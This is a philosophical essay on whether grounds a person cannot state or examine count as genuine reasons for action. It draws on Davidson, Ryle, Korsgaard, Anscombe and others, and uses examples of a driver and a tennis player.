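# Whether reasons that cannot be stated or examined are genuine reasons

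## What is being asked about reasons that cannot be stated?

People often act, judge and draw conclusions on grounds that they did not think of at the time, cannot put into words, or would deny if someone else suggested them. Philosophers disagree about whether such grounds are reasons or only causes, and about whether a process that runs on them counts as reasoning. Glas (2005) observes, in *In search for normativity of unconscious reasoning*, that he has no conscious reason for using the indicator when he turns left. He learned to do it in his driving lessons and it became routine, and he thinks that not being aware of it may even be the sign of an excellent driver. The question is whether a driver who signals without thinking about it has a reason for signalling.

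Glas thinks the driver obviously has reasons, even though she is not conscious of them. He was replying to the philosopher Jennifer Church, who found it deeply puzzling that people could be ignorant of their own reasons. Glas argues that life would be impossible if reasons had to be conscious, especially since people seem to have even more reasons for what they refrain from doing. The driver does not sound her horn at the junction or steer onto the pavement, and she gives no thought to why not. But Glas comes to share much of Church's puzzlement when he considers harder examples. Both can have a point, because "reason" and "ignorant" each have several meanings.

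### Three things called a reason

A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or belief, whether or not anyone responds to it. A *motivating reason* is the consideration for which someone acts or believes something. An *explanatory reason* is anything that explains why they acted or believed as they did, including causes that were not considerations for them. One fact can fill all three roles, which is why ordinary speech uses the word "reason" for all of them.

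The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses Shakespeare's Othello to distinguish normative, motivating and explanatory reasons. Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. She is not, and infidelity would hardly justify killing her anyway, so he has no normative reason to do it. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, since that is what weighs with him. Some philosophers would call a false consideration like this only an "apparent reason". His belief that she is unfaithful explains the killing, but that he believes it is a fact about his mind, which is not what he deliberates about.

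In the driver's case, the normative and explanatory reasons are easy to find. Other road users need to know where she is going, and that would count in favour of signalling even if she had never learned to do it. Her lessons and the habit they left explain why her hand moves. It remains open whether the other road users' need to know is also the reason *for which* she signals. Most of the dispute about reasons that people cannot state is of this sort. People can agree that the ground explains the action, and perhaps that it favours the action, and still disagree about whether the person acted on that ground.

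Normative reasons raise less difficulty here, since a fact can apparently favour an action without anyone knowing it. Suppose Nate loves surprise parties, but only when they surprise him. The party waiting at his house seems to be a reason for him to go home, though he could never act on it, because learning of the party would spoil it. Perspectivists disagree, holding that a fact bears on what someone ought to do only if she knows or could know it. But even their condition concerns her access to the fact, not whether she notices that she is acting on it.

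### Why a motivating reason is more than a cause

Someone hoovers early in the morning. She will have no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She may think both points favour hoovering now and yet act on only one of them. The philosopher Donald Davidson emphasised such cases in 1963 and argued that the reason she acts on, unlike a reason she merely has, causes her action.

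A wish and a belief can cause an action without being the reason for which it is done. Suppose that the thought of annoying the neighbour excites her so much that her hand jerks and hits the switch. Her wish and her belief have started the hoover, but she did not start it for that reason. Davidson required that they cause the action "in the right way", but this phrase does not explain what the right way is. A case adapted from the philosopher Warren Quinn shows what may be missing. A man has a brute disposition to turn on radios but sees nothing to be said for doing so. The disposition explains what he does, yet he seems not to act for a reason. Many philosophers conclude that a motivating reason must be something the agent takes to count in favour of her action. They disagree about whether she must believe that it is a reason or whether it need only seem to her to be one. Critics object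 that small children and animals appear to act for reasons without having the concept of a reason.

The driver is uncomfortably similar to the radio man. Like him, she has a disposition that a certain situation triggers, and at the junction she sees no particular reason in favor of what she is doing. If they differ, the difference cannot be in what goes through her mind at that moment.

The older text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives four explanations of Jess's visit to the hospital: she wanted to reassure her father, she always goes on Tuesdays, she is a dutiful daughter, and her father was in intensive care. Only the last gives the consideration that, from her point of view, favoured going. In the driver's case, "she always signals" resembles the explanation from Tuesdays, and "the cars behind need to know" resembles the one from intensive care. Both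 could be true, so pointing to the habit neither refutes nor establishes the claim that she has a reason.

To call a ground a motivating reason is also to say that it can be good or bad, and that the person who has it can be criticized for it. In *Beyond Words*, Ebels-Duggan (2017) contrasts asking why someone loves a person with asking why she has a headache. The question about the headache can only be a request for its cause. The question about love, she argues, can also be a request for a justification, even if the lover has trouble giving one.

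### Four demands on a reason

Asking whether the driver's reason is "conscious" combines four questions. Is she aware of it as she acts? Is it accessible, so that she would become aware of it if she asked herself why? Is it articulable, so that she could put it into words? And can she scrutinise it, by testing whether it supports what she bases on it and revising if it does not?

At the junction the driver fails the demand for awareness. If a passenger asks her about it a minute later, she answers at once that the cars behind need to know, so her ground is accessible and articulable. She can scrutinise it too. On an empty road she may notice that there is nobody to warn, and then either stop bothering or decide to keep the habit up for the day when she overlooks a cyclist. (One might worry that she has made the answer up on the spot. That is a worry about whether it is true, and her fluency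 does nothing to settle it.)

Small changes to the case show that a ground can meet one of the other demands and fail another. Suppose she slows down beside a parked van because something about the way it stands looks wrong. When she asks herself why, she can pick out that look again, but all she can say is "it looked wrong". Her ground is accessible to her, but she cannot articulate it. Or suppose she signals because "you always signal before a turn" but has no idea what signals are for. She can state that ground instantly, but she cannot judge whether it supports signalling when nobody is there to see. She can also state a ground without having access to it. Her instructor might tell her that she brakes early at a certain corner because of a near miss last winter. She could believe him and repeat it to others, and still find nothing of the kind when she looks for her own reason.

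Standard theories of action require less than any of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts require that a person at least believe the consideration for which she acts, and some require that she know it. Belief alone does not require awareness, since most people believe that oranges are not green without ever having thought about it. Wiland (2015), in *Reasons for action*, reports the stronger idea that someone who acts for a reason typically knows it in a distinctively first-personal way. It matters a great deal whether this could always be true, rather than just typically.

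A person may be unable to state a reason because they lack words that somebody else could supply, or because no adequate words exist. Ebels-Duggan argues for the second possibility using an example of two students who both believe that Shakespeare is a great writer. One has memorised a list of great writers and the other has read the plays. She thinks the student who read the plays has better grounds, and that even an expert teacher could not state those grounds completely, because otherwise a student could gain the same appreciation from the teacher's report alone. She concludes that a person can have adequate reasons without being able to say what they are.

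Scrutiny also needs defining. According to Glas, Church distinguishes having access to a reason from recognising it *as* a reason, which requires at least implicit assent to its content. In *Space and Normativity*, Church (2005) adds that being on the right track feels much the same "whether or not we can say what that track is", and that someone can realise she has made a wrong turn without knowing which turn it was. If so, a person can notice an error without putting it into words. But that only begins the test, since she must still find out what went wrong before she can revise her reason rather than merely turn back.

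### Kinds of unconscious ground

An *unconscious reason* is a motivating reason that the person is unaware of when she acts. The candidates for reasons that cannot be stated differ a good deal, and an argument that works for one may not work for another.

The driver's ground is *unattended*, meaning that she isn't thinking of it but could if she cared to. Nautilus' *Many of Our Beliefs Are Unconscious* points out that a learner does everything in the car consciously at first and drives safely only once much of it is automatic. It asks whether her thoughts stopped being thoughts when she had learned. The same puzzle arises for reasons. It would be odd if warning the cars behind was her reason in the third lesson and stopped being so because she improved. But practice might remove the consideration and leave only the movement.

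*Tacit* grounds are those a person relies on in exercising a skill. *Unconscious Reasons* (Matthews 2005) describes a good tennis player who has reasons for her strokes but may be unable, even afterwards, to explain why she moved her racket as she did. English speakers say "cute old purple house" and never "purple old cute house", but most don't know that they follow an order, so they couldn't cite it if asked why.

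A ground is *repressed* when something in the person keeps her from being aware of it, so that she may sincerely deny it. Milder self-deception works in a similar way. Matthews imagines a man who gives money to a beggar and credits his own high principles, when perhaps he wants other people to see him doing the right thing. He may know that people are watching without realizing that this is why he gives.

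The last kind is *subpersonal* grounds, such as the slight difference between the two eyes' images that the visual system uses to work out depth. The driver relies on this difference at every junction, but she could not bring it to mind however much she asked herself why.

Matthews warns against equating the conscious with the rational and the unconscious with the non-rational. The headache supports him, since it is conscious but nobody has it for a reason. The dispute is over whether the tennis player also supports him, by acting for a reason without being conscious of it.

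### Whose ground is it?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the distinction between personal and subpersonal levels in 1969. The *personal level* concerns what the whole person thinks or does, such as recognising a painting or deciding to turn left. The *subpersonal level* concerns what parts of her brain or mind do. For instance, psychologists explain mental arithmetic by a "phonological loop" that stores and rehearses speech-like sounds. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the Pittsburgh School of philosophers matched this distinction to an older one between a "space of reasons" and a "space of causes". On their reading, personal-level explanations concern how rational beings ought to think and act, while subpersonal ones describe how mechanisms in the brain work.

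The boundary matters because a motivating reason has to be the person's own. If a ground plays a role only in her visual system, it may explain what she does, but it is hard to see how she could be acting for it. Glas requires that a reason hold "for me" and not merely for a body, even if the body is mine. Whether a person can act for a tacit or repressed ground therefore depends partly on which side of the boundary it falls.

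There is no generally accepted way to distinguish the personal from the subpersonal. Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, finds that writers apply the two words to states, facts, explanations, events and levels. On one test, a piece of thinking belongs to the person if she is consciously aware of it. This would rule out unconscious reasons without argument, and it fits badly with the unspoken belief about oranges. On a second test, a piece of thinking belongs to the person if it is suitably integrated into her behaviour. The driver's signalling passes easily, since it depends on where she means to go. But it is unclear how much integration is enough, and whether reflexes count. If a little is enough, almost anything that guides behaviour belongs to the person, though it still need not be a reason. Speakers who order their adjectives correctly have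 a skill that is surely theirs, yet it is far from clear that they take anything to favour "old purple" over "purple old".

The two levels can also describe the same process, as two branches of physics can describe the same gas. A complete account of the nerves and muscles behind the driver's signal would therefore leave open whether she signalled for a reason.

### Having a reason and reasoning

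Having a reason is a state, whereas reasoning is an activity. Jenkin (2025), in *Encapsulated Failures*, recalls Odysseus sailing away from the Cyclops he has blinded. Odysseus feels the pull of a strong reason to keep his name secret, because the giant's father is the god of the sea, but pride overcomes him and he does not act on it. The driver, by contrast, may act for a reason without doing any reasoning at the time. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, describe practical reason as the capacity to resolve "through reflection" what one is to do, and she reflects on nothing at the junction. Someone could accept that she has a reason and still deny that any unconscious process in her amounts to reasoning.

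Church defends the bolder claim that there is unconscious reasoning. Glas reports that she models it on finding one's way through space, and that its medium cannot represent "if", "or", "not" or the order of events but is more concrete and flexible than verbal thought. Glas asks why this should count as reasoning and not as a mechanism underneath conscious thought. He argues that either its standards of correctness are those of conscious thought, in which case it is hardly a different kind of reasoning, or they reduce to bodily urges, which are not standards. Church accepts the first option and sees no harm in it, because she thinks the feeling of getting something right already contains a standard. Her reply works only if the feeling tracks whether one thought supports another, and does not just accompany the step between them. The same distinction separates *inference*, which is coming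 to a conclusion on the basis of premises, from one thought merely causing the next.

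## Can someone act for a reason without thinking of it?

According to a well-known regress argument, people must be able to act for reasons they do not think of, because otherwise nobody could act for a reason at all. The argument takes the claim that someone must think of her reason before she can act on it, and applies it to the thinking itself.

### Why thinking cannot always come first

Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the view that people behave rationally only when they have first talked themselves into it by silent argument. One of his objections was that seeing a joke takes intelligence, yet nobody argues herself into seeing one. His other objection was logical: the view leads to an infinite regress. People can talk themselves into things well or badly, so if every intelligent act required a good piece of self-persuasion beforehand, that self-persuasion would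 require another to make sure its arguments were cogent, and so on without end. Ryle compared this to borrowing, since nobody could get a loan if nobody had any money.

Ryle was writing about intelligence, but people also do stupid things for reasons. Matthews applies the argument directly to reasons. He notes that thinking through one's reasons is itself an action that people have reasons for doing. If people had to think through all their reasons before acting, they would first have to think through their reasons for thinking, and so on, so they could never act. His tennis player, for example, could never play a stroke.

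Matthews adapted the example from Ryle, whose 1946 address uses chess players and cooks, but it conflates the regress with a lack of time to deliberate. A tennis player has no time to deliberate before each stroke, whereas someone playing chess by post has days. The regress applies equally to both, since it would prevent even a player with unlimited time from taking the first step. The lack of time shows only that the tennis player did not deliberate.

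In 2012 the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder gave a more general version, which covers thinking about what to believe as well as about what to do. In outline:

1. Deliberating is something that people do voluntarily.
2. People do voluntary things for reasons.
3. Suppose that acting for a reason always depends on deliberating.
4. Then deliberating for a reason depends on a further act of deliberating, which depends on another, without end.
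5. So nobody could ever act for a reason. People do, so the supposition is false.

Arpaly and Schroeder also mean to rule out the reply that the driver's signal counts as done for a reason because she thought about signalling years ago, in her lessons. She had reasons for thinking about it then, so that thinking would need earlier thinking behind it, and so on, but she had done only a finite amount of thinking before her lessons.

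They also include deliberation that never happens. Perhaps the driver acts for a reason because she *would* have arrived at that reason if she had deliberated. The regress is less obviously fatal to this version, since an endless series of hypothetical deliberations takes no time. But if the driver would cite the cars behind her after deliberating, something about her now makes that true. If the same thing causes her to signal, deliberating would only reveal a reason she already had. If something else causes her to signal, the imagined deliberation is irrelevant to why she did it.

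One could also stop the series by denying the second step. People often start weighing things up because a doubt strikes them, and it is not clear that they do so for a reason. But this reply does not help much, because a spontaneous train of thought has no obvious advantage over a spontaneous stroke. If such a thought can make what follows it an action for a reason, it is hard to see why the stroke could not be one without any prior thought.

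A reviewer of Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds their regress argument "somewhat inconclusive", because regress arguments are always hard to establish and opponents have several defences left. That seems fair when the argument is used against the claim that acting for a reason requires only that deliberation be possible. The argument looks much stronger against the claim that people must actually deliberate first.

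Deliberation must also stop somewhere. Small observes in *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge* that a plan will never lead to action unless it ends in something the person can just do without more planning. Ryle illustrates a related difficulty with a stupid chess player who has memorised every maxim a clever one can teach him. He may still not see that a maxim fits the current position, and another maxim about when to apply maxims would not help. (A similar regress threatens accounts of inference.) Even a carefully deliberated action therefore relies on know-how that the deliberation did not provide.

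### Recognising a reason without deliberating

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds that a person acts for a reason only if she recognises some consideration as a reason and this recognition moves her to act. McAninch (2015) calls this the guidance condition. It does not explicitly require deliberation. A tennis player could perhaps meet it in the half second she has, because people can recognise things about as fast as they see them.

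Korsgaard discusses a man who puts a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink and believes that there is a pencil sharpener in front of him. His desire and his belief cause his action, but the combination is mad. If somebody conditions him to put the coin in a drinks machine instead, he does the correct thing. Yet on Korsgaard's view he is no more rational than before, because the desire and the belief are merely operating in him, and to act rationally he has to put them together himself.

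The philosopher Peter Railton replied that recognition might also merely happen to a person. McAninch gives the example of someone who wants more satisfying work, believes that a new job would provide it, and judges that this is a reason to look for one. Her other attitudes may have produced that judgement without her recognising them as reasons. If the want and the belief can operate blindly in her, so can the judgement. To rule this out, she would have to recognise a reason for making the judgement, and then a reason for recognising that reason.

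As McAninch reconstructs her view, Korsgaard answers that the series ends in principles that nobody can act without following. One of them is to take the means to one's ends. No one needs a further reason to follow it, because someone who didn't follow it at all would not be acting. A person can still follow it badly, just as someone who splashes and flails in a pool is trying to swim and swimming poorly.

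McAninch asks whether a person following such a principle must recognise that it supports what she is about to do, and be moved by recognising this. If she must, the regress continues. If she need not, the principle can guide her without that recognition, and it is unclear why an ordinary reason could not do the same. Korsgaard could not escape the problem just by insisting that principles differ from reasons, because she required recognition in order to exclude people who do the right thing by luck, and people can also conform to a principle by luck. McAninch concludes that someone can act for a reason without recognising it as one.

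This dilemma seems to defeat the guidance condition as he states it, but Korsgaard has a way out. She writes that a principle is "embodied" in seeing certain considerations as reasons, and is not an extra thought about them. She could treat recognition similarly, so that a player recognises the open side of the court as a reason *in* hitting the ball there because it is open. The regress would not start, because there would be no second state that needed a reason of its own. But the tennis player meets that condition simply by playing the stroke for that reason, so nobody could use it to exclude her.

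Another objection to views like Korsgaard's is that weak-willed people apparently act against their own judgement of what they should do. Silverstein, in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, notes that many philosophers find such arguments inconclusive, because a theory's defenders can always redescribe the case so that the person was not really acting against her judgement. The regress argument doesn't depend on cases of this kind.

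### What the regress leaves open

The regress proves only that *some* actions for reasons happen without prior deliberation, not that signalling at a junction or playing a tennis stroke is one of them. Arpaly and Schroeder also claim that once people see that such actions must exist, they can recognise them everywhere, and that deliberation is a valuable tool people use now and then. This is plausible, but it rests on what ordinary cases look like, not on the regress.

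The regress is also no objection to requiring that people be able to find or state their reasons *afterwards*, because this requires nothing to happen before the stroke and so cannot prevent it from starting.

Schlosser defends roughly this kind of demand in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*. He says we usually reason with reasons, not about them, so taking something as a reason can't require the thought "this favours that". It also can't require that the person once considered the matter and made up her mind, since something may simply strike her as a good reason in a new situation. As a first approximation, he proposes that someone takes a consideration as a reason for an action if she is disposed to give it when asked what justifies that action. But she has this disposition all the time, so he adds that for the reason to figure in her actual decision, something must also happen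 in her mind on that occasion.

McAninch proposes a weaker condition, which concerns whether someone is *answerable* for what she did rather than whether she acted for a reason. The condition is that, if she learned what her reason was, she could either accept it or reject it and change her behaviour accordingly. In one of his examples, Lilith abandons an important project to sit beside an old friend who has had an accident. She realises how much the friendship matters to her only when the friend asks her why. McAninch thinks she had already acted for that reason.

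Lilith can state her reason once someone asks. Matthews's player may be unable to explain her stroke even then, but this part of the example is a claim about what experts are like, and the regress does not support it. Ryle holds that it is always possible "in principle, if not in practice" to state the reasons for a skilled person's actions, but also that experts in disciplines such as tactics can only show us what they know. The two remarks are consistent if someone other than the expert states the reasons. Ryle thinks that Aristotle did this for people who already argued well, and a coach might do it for a tennis player who cannot explain her own stroke.

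The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus went further than Matthews. According to *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), he claimed that experts generally cannot give reasons for their actions, because long experience has shaped their responses and awareness arises only when something resists or breaks down. *Applying Intelligence to the Reflexes* (Sutton, McIlwain and colleagues, 2011) quotes him as denying that fully absorbed activity has any place for "mindfulness".

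Philosophers who agree with Dreyfus cite psychological findings that experts can choke under pressure, may remember little of a performance afterwards, and sometimes give sincere but false accounts of how they did it. *Do we reflect while performing skillful actions* draws a more limited conclusion from the same evidence. It argues that the findings count against views in the tradition of the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who tied intentional action to the answers an agent would give when asked why, but also support the idea that any skilled action requires control over what one attends to. This is plausible for choking, since a player who chokes when she watches her own wrist may still need to watch the ball.

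Dow (2017) also disagrees with Dreyfus. He concedes that fluent agents are not explicitly thinking about themselves, but argues that they are aware of acting because they know their aims. If he is right, a player absorbed in a rally has more to draw on when she answers questions afterwards than Dreyfus allows.

### What separates a reason from a mere cause

If the player neither deliberates nor recognises her reason as a reason, something else must distinguish her stroke from a sneeze. Davidson's answer was that a desire and a belief cause the stroke and make it look sensible. She wants to win the point and believes that hitting down the line will win it. She need not have reasoned from one to the other. Schlosser explains that, on this view, it is arguably enough that she is disposed to reason from ends to means.

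Davidson called the pair of a desire and a belief the reason. But people who say why they did something seldom mention their desires. Schlosser's example is Pete, who takes an umbrella, perhaps out of habit, because there are thick clouds overhead. Pete takes the clouds as his reason, not his desire to stay dry. So if a motivating reason is a consideration, Davidson's pair is better understood as what makes a consideration *someone's* reason.

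The pair can also cause an action in the wrong way, as when the hand jerked onto the hoover's switch. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson's own 1973 example is a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens.

One cannot identify deviant chains just by looking for an odd link, such as nervousness, between the thought and the action. Nerves can help people act well, and an anxious player may reach the ball sooner because of them. Even in the normal case, many processes come between a want and a muscle movement, and the agent knows nothing about most of them.

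Schlosser thinks a more serious problem for Davidson is that people can want something without seeing anything good in it. Davidson later held that wanting something just is seeing it as desirable. Schlosser finds this unconvincing because people often have desires that conflict with their own evaluations. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers thinks the ordinary model of belief and desire gets much right about decisions but overlooks pleasure and displeasure, which play a role in nearly all of them. That omission could matter for skill, since players often go by what feels right.

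A more promising explanation of the "right way" depends on what would have happened if the facts had been different. Suppose the climber could only have got rid of the weight by unclipping a metal catch. His fingers would still have gone slack, because that depended on his fright and not on what would achieve his aim. The tennis player's stroke, by contrast, does depend on what would achieve her aim. On this view, someone acts for a consideration when her behaviour varies with it in a way that serves her purposes. *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle's later book, makes a related proposal: an act done on purpose differs from an absent-minded one that looks the same in the testable claims that explain and predict what the person does, not in a hidden act of thinking beforehand.

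Railton describes people who act skilfully without supervising themselves as fluent agents. In a passage that McAninch quotes, he says that the "real me" is the whole organism, with its beliefs, emotions and desires working together, rather than an internal manager. If so, a player's stroke can be her own even if no part of her stood back and approved it.

The philosophers Michael Brownstein and Alex Madva argue that even automatic responses can be sensitive to norms. On their account, a person feels a tension and acts to resolve it. A visitor who stands too close to a large painting may feel that something is off and step back until the feeling goes. As she moves, she gets closer to or further from the right distance without having to judge that it is two metres.

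Recent work on athletes reaches similar conclusions. *Normatively guided embodied agency* (2026) proposes combining the view that explicit intentions guide skilled action with the view that expertise is mostly habit, because neither alone accounts for the purposes and standards of athletic performance. *Bodily minded skill* (2026) argues that people in "flow" act just as intentionally as those who achieve the same result without it, and deserve as much credit.

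The case for habits is similar. *Habitual agency* (Owens, 2017) treats acting from habit as an exception to the idea that people exercise their freedom by acting on their view of what they ought to do. Owens notes that many people regard habit as a form of reflex. Whether the driver's signal is a reflex depends on what it responds to, and comparing a tennis stroke with a blink shows how to find out.

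### A stroke and a blink

A tennis player blinks when a ball flies past her face, then returns the next ball down the line, where her opponent has left a gap. A ball triggers each response, both are over before she could think about them, and both do her some good. There is even a normative reason for the blink, since it protects her eye, so the stroke doesn't differ from it in that respect either.

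If she knows that a sheet of glass stands between her and the ball, she won't swing, because she knows the ball can't reach her. But she may well still blink, because this knowledge doesn't affect the blink.

If there is no glass and she now wants to keep a rally going with a child, she hits the ball gently to the child's forehand. She still blinks if a ball comes at her face, just as fast as she did in the match. The stroke serves whatever purpose she has at the time, while the blink protects her eye whether or not she is trying to protect it.

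Next, we can keep her purpose the same and move the gap. If her opponent covers the line and leaves the other side open, the player hits to the other side. If she had gone down the line regardless, the gap would not have been her reason for aiming there, however sincerely she mentioned it afterwards. The same method helps to separate two considerations that usually go together. If opponents who leave a gap also tend to be off balance, we would have to look at balls where there is a gap but the opponent is steady to find out which she responds to.

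Her ability to explain a movement seems to have little bearing on whether she made it for a reason. Suppose she could fluently explain the blink by saying "it might have hit my eye". That would be true, and a good reason to shut her eyes, but it was not her reason for blinking, since she would have blinked without it. If she could no longer explain the stroke, it would still follow the gap and serve her aim. This is the best evidence for Matthews's side, because being able to explain the stroke seems to make no difference to what controls it.

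Which muscles she uses also doesn't determine whether she acts for a reason. If she blinks to get dust out of her eye, she blinks for a reason. If excitement at seeing the gap makes her arm jerk, and the ball happens to land there, she wins the point through a deviant causal chain rather than by hitting the ball there for a reason.

Ryle adds a test based on learning. A circus seal can perform complicated tricks, but only because someone has drilled it into blind habits. A soldier who learns to shoot also learns to judge his own performance, including what counts as a mistake and how to correct it. If a coach has drilled a player to go down the line off every low ball, her return may look perfect, but she is closer to the seal if she keeps hitting it there when her opponent is already waiting for it.

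But an action that varies with the facts is not necessarily done for a reason. The man with a brute disposition to turn on radios reaches round furniture, tries another switch if the first one fails, and leaves a radio alone if it is already on, yet he seems to have no reason for what he does. The obvious difference is that the player's stroke serves something she cares about, while he has no further purpose in turning on the radio. On this account, she acts for a reason mainly because of her purposes, and it remains open whether she must also see something good in what she is doing.

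Another problem is how finely to divide the stroke. The player may be able to say that she went down the line because of the gap, but not why her wrist turned as it did. She can then state her reason for the stroke, and the turn of the wrist may simply be how she carried it out. In Matthews's example, she cannot explain why she moves her racket "this way or that", which could refer to the stroke or to the turn of the wrist. The example gives her a reason she cannot state only if she turned her wrist for a separate reason. This is supported by the fact that the turn varies with the spin on the ball and helps her to win the point. But the way her visual system works out the ball's distance also varies with the facts and helps her to win the point, and few people would say that she works out the distance for reasons. Counting the wrist but not the eyes therefore requires a further condition.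 Schlosser's would not help, because it also excludes the wrist if she could never offer the spin as her justification.

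## Why might a reason have to be one its owner can state?

The further condition might be that people must be able to state the considerations they act on. The tennis player can say that she aimed for the gap, but not how she judged the ball's distance. The requirement would also exclude whatever prompted the turn of her wrist, if she has no idea what it was.

Philosophers have given four main arguments for this requirement or something close to it, based on what it is to act intentionally, how people justify themselves to one another, the difference between a reason and an impulse, and what makes an action rational.

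### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes this sense from two others. If I say that the cafeteria is serving chips and you ask why, I may answer that I read it on a sign, which is my evidence. If you ask why the lights went out, I may answer that a fuse blew, which is a cause. If you ask why a man walked out of a lecture, I may answer that he needed more coffee, which is his reason.

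To define the third sense, Anscombe looked at answers that reject the question, such as "I did not know I was doing that". Fileva (2013), in *A Puzzle About Knowledge in Action*, imagines asking an officemate why he is tapping on the floor. He might say he is keeping time to a song. But if he says he hadn't realised he was tapping, it would be absurd to insist that he still hasn't said why. He had no reason for tapping, because he didn't know he was doing it.

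The argument runs as follows:

1. Someone who does a thing for a reason does it intentionally.
2. If she does it intentionally, the question "Why?" applies to it.
3. The question does not apply if she does not know that she is doing it.
4. So nobody does a thing for a reason without knowing that she is doing it.

This seems right for the tapping. Anscombe also points out that one action has many descriptions, and that the agent may know it under only some of them. So on this view, if the tennis player knows that she is hitting down the line but not that she is turning her wrist, she hits down the line for a reason but does not turn her wrist for one.

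But the argument requires only that the agent know *what* she is doing, not why. Anscombe does hold that people often know both "without observation". I can usually say how my legs are placed without relying on a tingle in my knee, and I can similarly say what I am doing without looking. Speaks reconstructs her as holding that someone acts intentionally when she knows in this way both what she is doing and what caused it. He thinks self-deception refutes that account, since a self-deceived person can act intentionally while being wrong about why. Anscombe herself says that answering "I don't know why I did it" does not reject the question "Why?", so the question can apply to someone who has no answer to it.

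The philosopher Kieran Setiya argues for the stronger requirement, that a person who acts for a reason knows what the reason is. Fileva retells his example of a student whose parents have pressured him into studying law. The student works less than his classmates, often feels lethargic and never gets good grades. These facts unconsciously move him to give up law school, and the decision seems capricious to him. He leaves intentionally, but Setiya denies that he leaves for those reasons. This is plausible, because if a friend later explained the decision to him, he would seem to be learning what caused it rather than what his reason was.

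Fileva agrees about the student but thinks Setiya asks for too much. In her example, Jane hesitates over a letter addressed to her younger sister and then opens it. Jane thinks she is protecting her sister from a bad influence, but she is mostly curious. She has deliberated, nobody has forced her, and we would hold her accountable, so Fileva concludes that she acts for reasons even though she is wrong about what they are. Fileva therefore requires only that an agent have some explanation, even a false one, that makes her action intelligible, that she would be deterred from acting if she had none, and that she know in basic terms what she is doing, such as opening a letter.

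This proposal requires a person to be able to state a reason, but not necessarily the one that moved her. That may settle whether Jane acted for reasons, but not whether her curiosity was one of them. It is hard to see how a false story about protecting her sister could make her curiosity one.

### Giving and asking for reasons

According to Frey (2023), Anscombe wanted to ground intention in the practice of asking for and giving reasons that both justify and explain what people do. Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom gave that practice an even larger role. Sellars argued in 1956 that to say someone knows something is to place her state in the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say, and not just to describe that state. Brandom later compared the practice to a game in which the players keep score of one another. Someone who makes a claim commits herself to what follows from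 it, and to defending it if others have grounds for challenging her. A parrot trained to say "red" whenever it sees something red may be as reliable as a person, but it makes no claim, because it doesn't know what follows from something being red or what would rule that out.

We can turn these ideas into an argument about reasons:

1. What makes a consideration a reason is what it supports and what would count against it.
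2. So for it to be *someone's* reason, she must be answerable for those connections, and not merely respond to it reliably as the parrot responds to red.
3. People are answerable in this way only as participants in a practice of asking one another for reasons.
4. A participant must be able to say what her reasons are when someone asks.
5. So a reason must be one that its owner can state.

This argument is the most direct of the four. It explains why nobody credits the visual system with reasons, since we cannot ask it to defend its estimate of the ball's distance. It also avoids the deliberation regress, because a person can defend a judgment after making it.

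Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, accepts that adults take part in this practice but denies that all reasoning belongs to it. Someone can choose chocolate ice cream because she likes it, or be sad because she has lost something she values, without representing these facts as reasons. Defenders of the practice could reply that she would cite them if asked. But Smithies adds that even adults who can generally state their reasons cannot always do so accurately.

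This exposes a gap between the fourth step and the conclusion. The tennis player gives and asks for reasons all day, so she is a participant. It may follow that she must be able to state *some* of her reasons, but it doesn't follow that she must be able to state all of them. A defender of the argument could say that each challenge concerns a particular act, and that a player who can't answer it loses her standing on that point. But her coach might answer for her by explaining that a ball with that much spin would have gone long if she had kept her wrist still. The idea of a shared practice doesn't show that the person who acted must give the answer herself.

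### Stepping back from an impulse

Korsgaard argues that self-conscious creatures have a problem that other animals lack. A person can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives her a reason, and until she has some answer, the impulse alone doesn't settle what she will do. The philosopher John McDowell makes a similar claim in a passage quoted by Hofmann (2024) in *Rationality and Reflection*. McDowell says that what matters is the capacity to step back and assess whether supposed reasons warrant an action or belief. Someone who has this capacity but isn't using it can still respond to reasons "as the reasons they are", so the driver who signals without thinking meets his condition.

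An example from Silverstein shows why such a capacity might be necessary. A man with an extreme phobia of fire hears the alarm and immediately sprints for the exit. The alarm is a good reason to leave the building, and he leaves because of it. But he would run whether or not it favoured leaving, so its being a reason seems to play no part in what he does. Silverstein attributes the running to the man's fear rather than to the man himself. With McDowell's claim added, the argument is:

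1. To act for a reason, a person must respond to it *as* a reason. Its apparent power to justify must make a difference to what she does.
2. She can respond in this way only if she takes it to justify her action.
3. She can take it to justify her action only if she is able to step back and ask whether it does.

Philosophers have rejected each of these premises. Setiya rejects the first. He describes a man who runs out of a burning house and, when asked why, says that the house is on fire. Reminded that his family is still inside, the man admits that the danger doesn't justify his running away, but insists that it is his reason for running. For Setiya, the answer to "Why?" explains the action and need not justify it. Silverstein finds this view coherent but objects that it treats acting for reasons and responding to justifications as separate capacities, and leaves unexplained why, as he thinks,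 we never find the first without the second.

Silverstein prefers to reject the second premise, following a suggestion by the philosopher David Velleman. A thought about Clark Kent is a thought about Superman, even if the thinker doesn't know that they are the same person. Similarly, someone might respond to a consideration's power to justify while thinking of it only as something that would make sense of her action. But this works only if making sense of an action and justifying it are the same property. If they are different properties that always occur together, she has responded only to what makes sense of her action. Silverstein therefore concludes that the reply requires a reductive account of reasons, on which the power to justify is identical to something we can describe without using words like "justify" or "ought". He accepts such an account, though many philosophers think none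 is possible.

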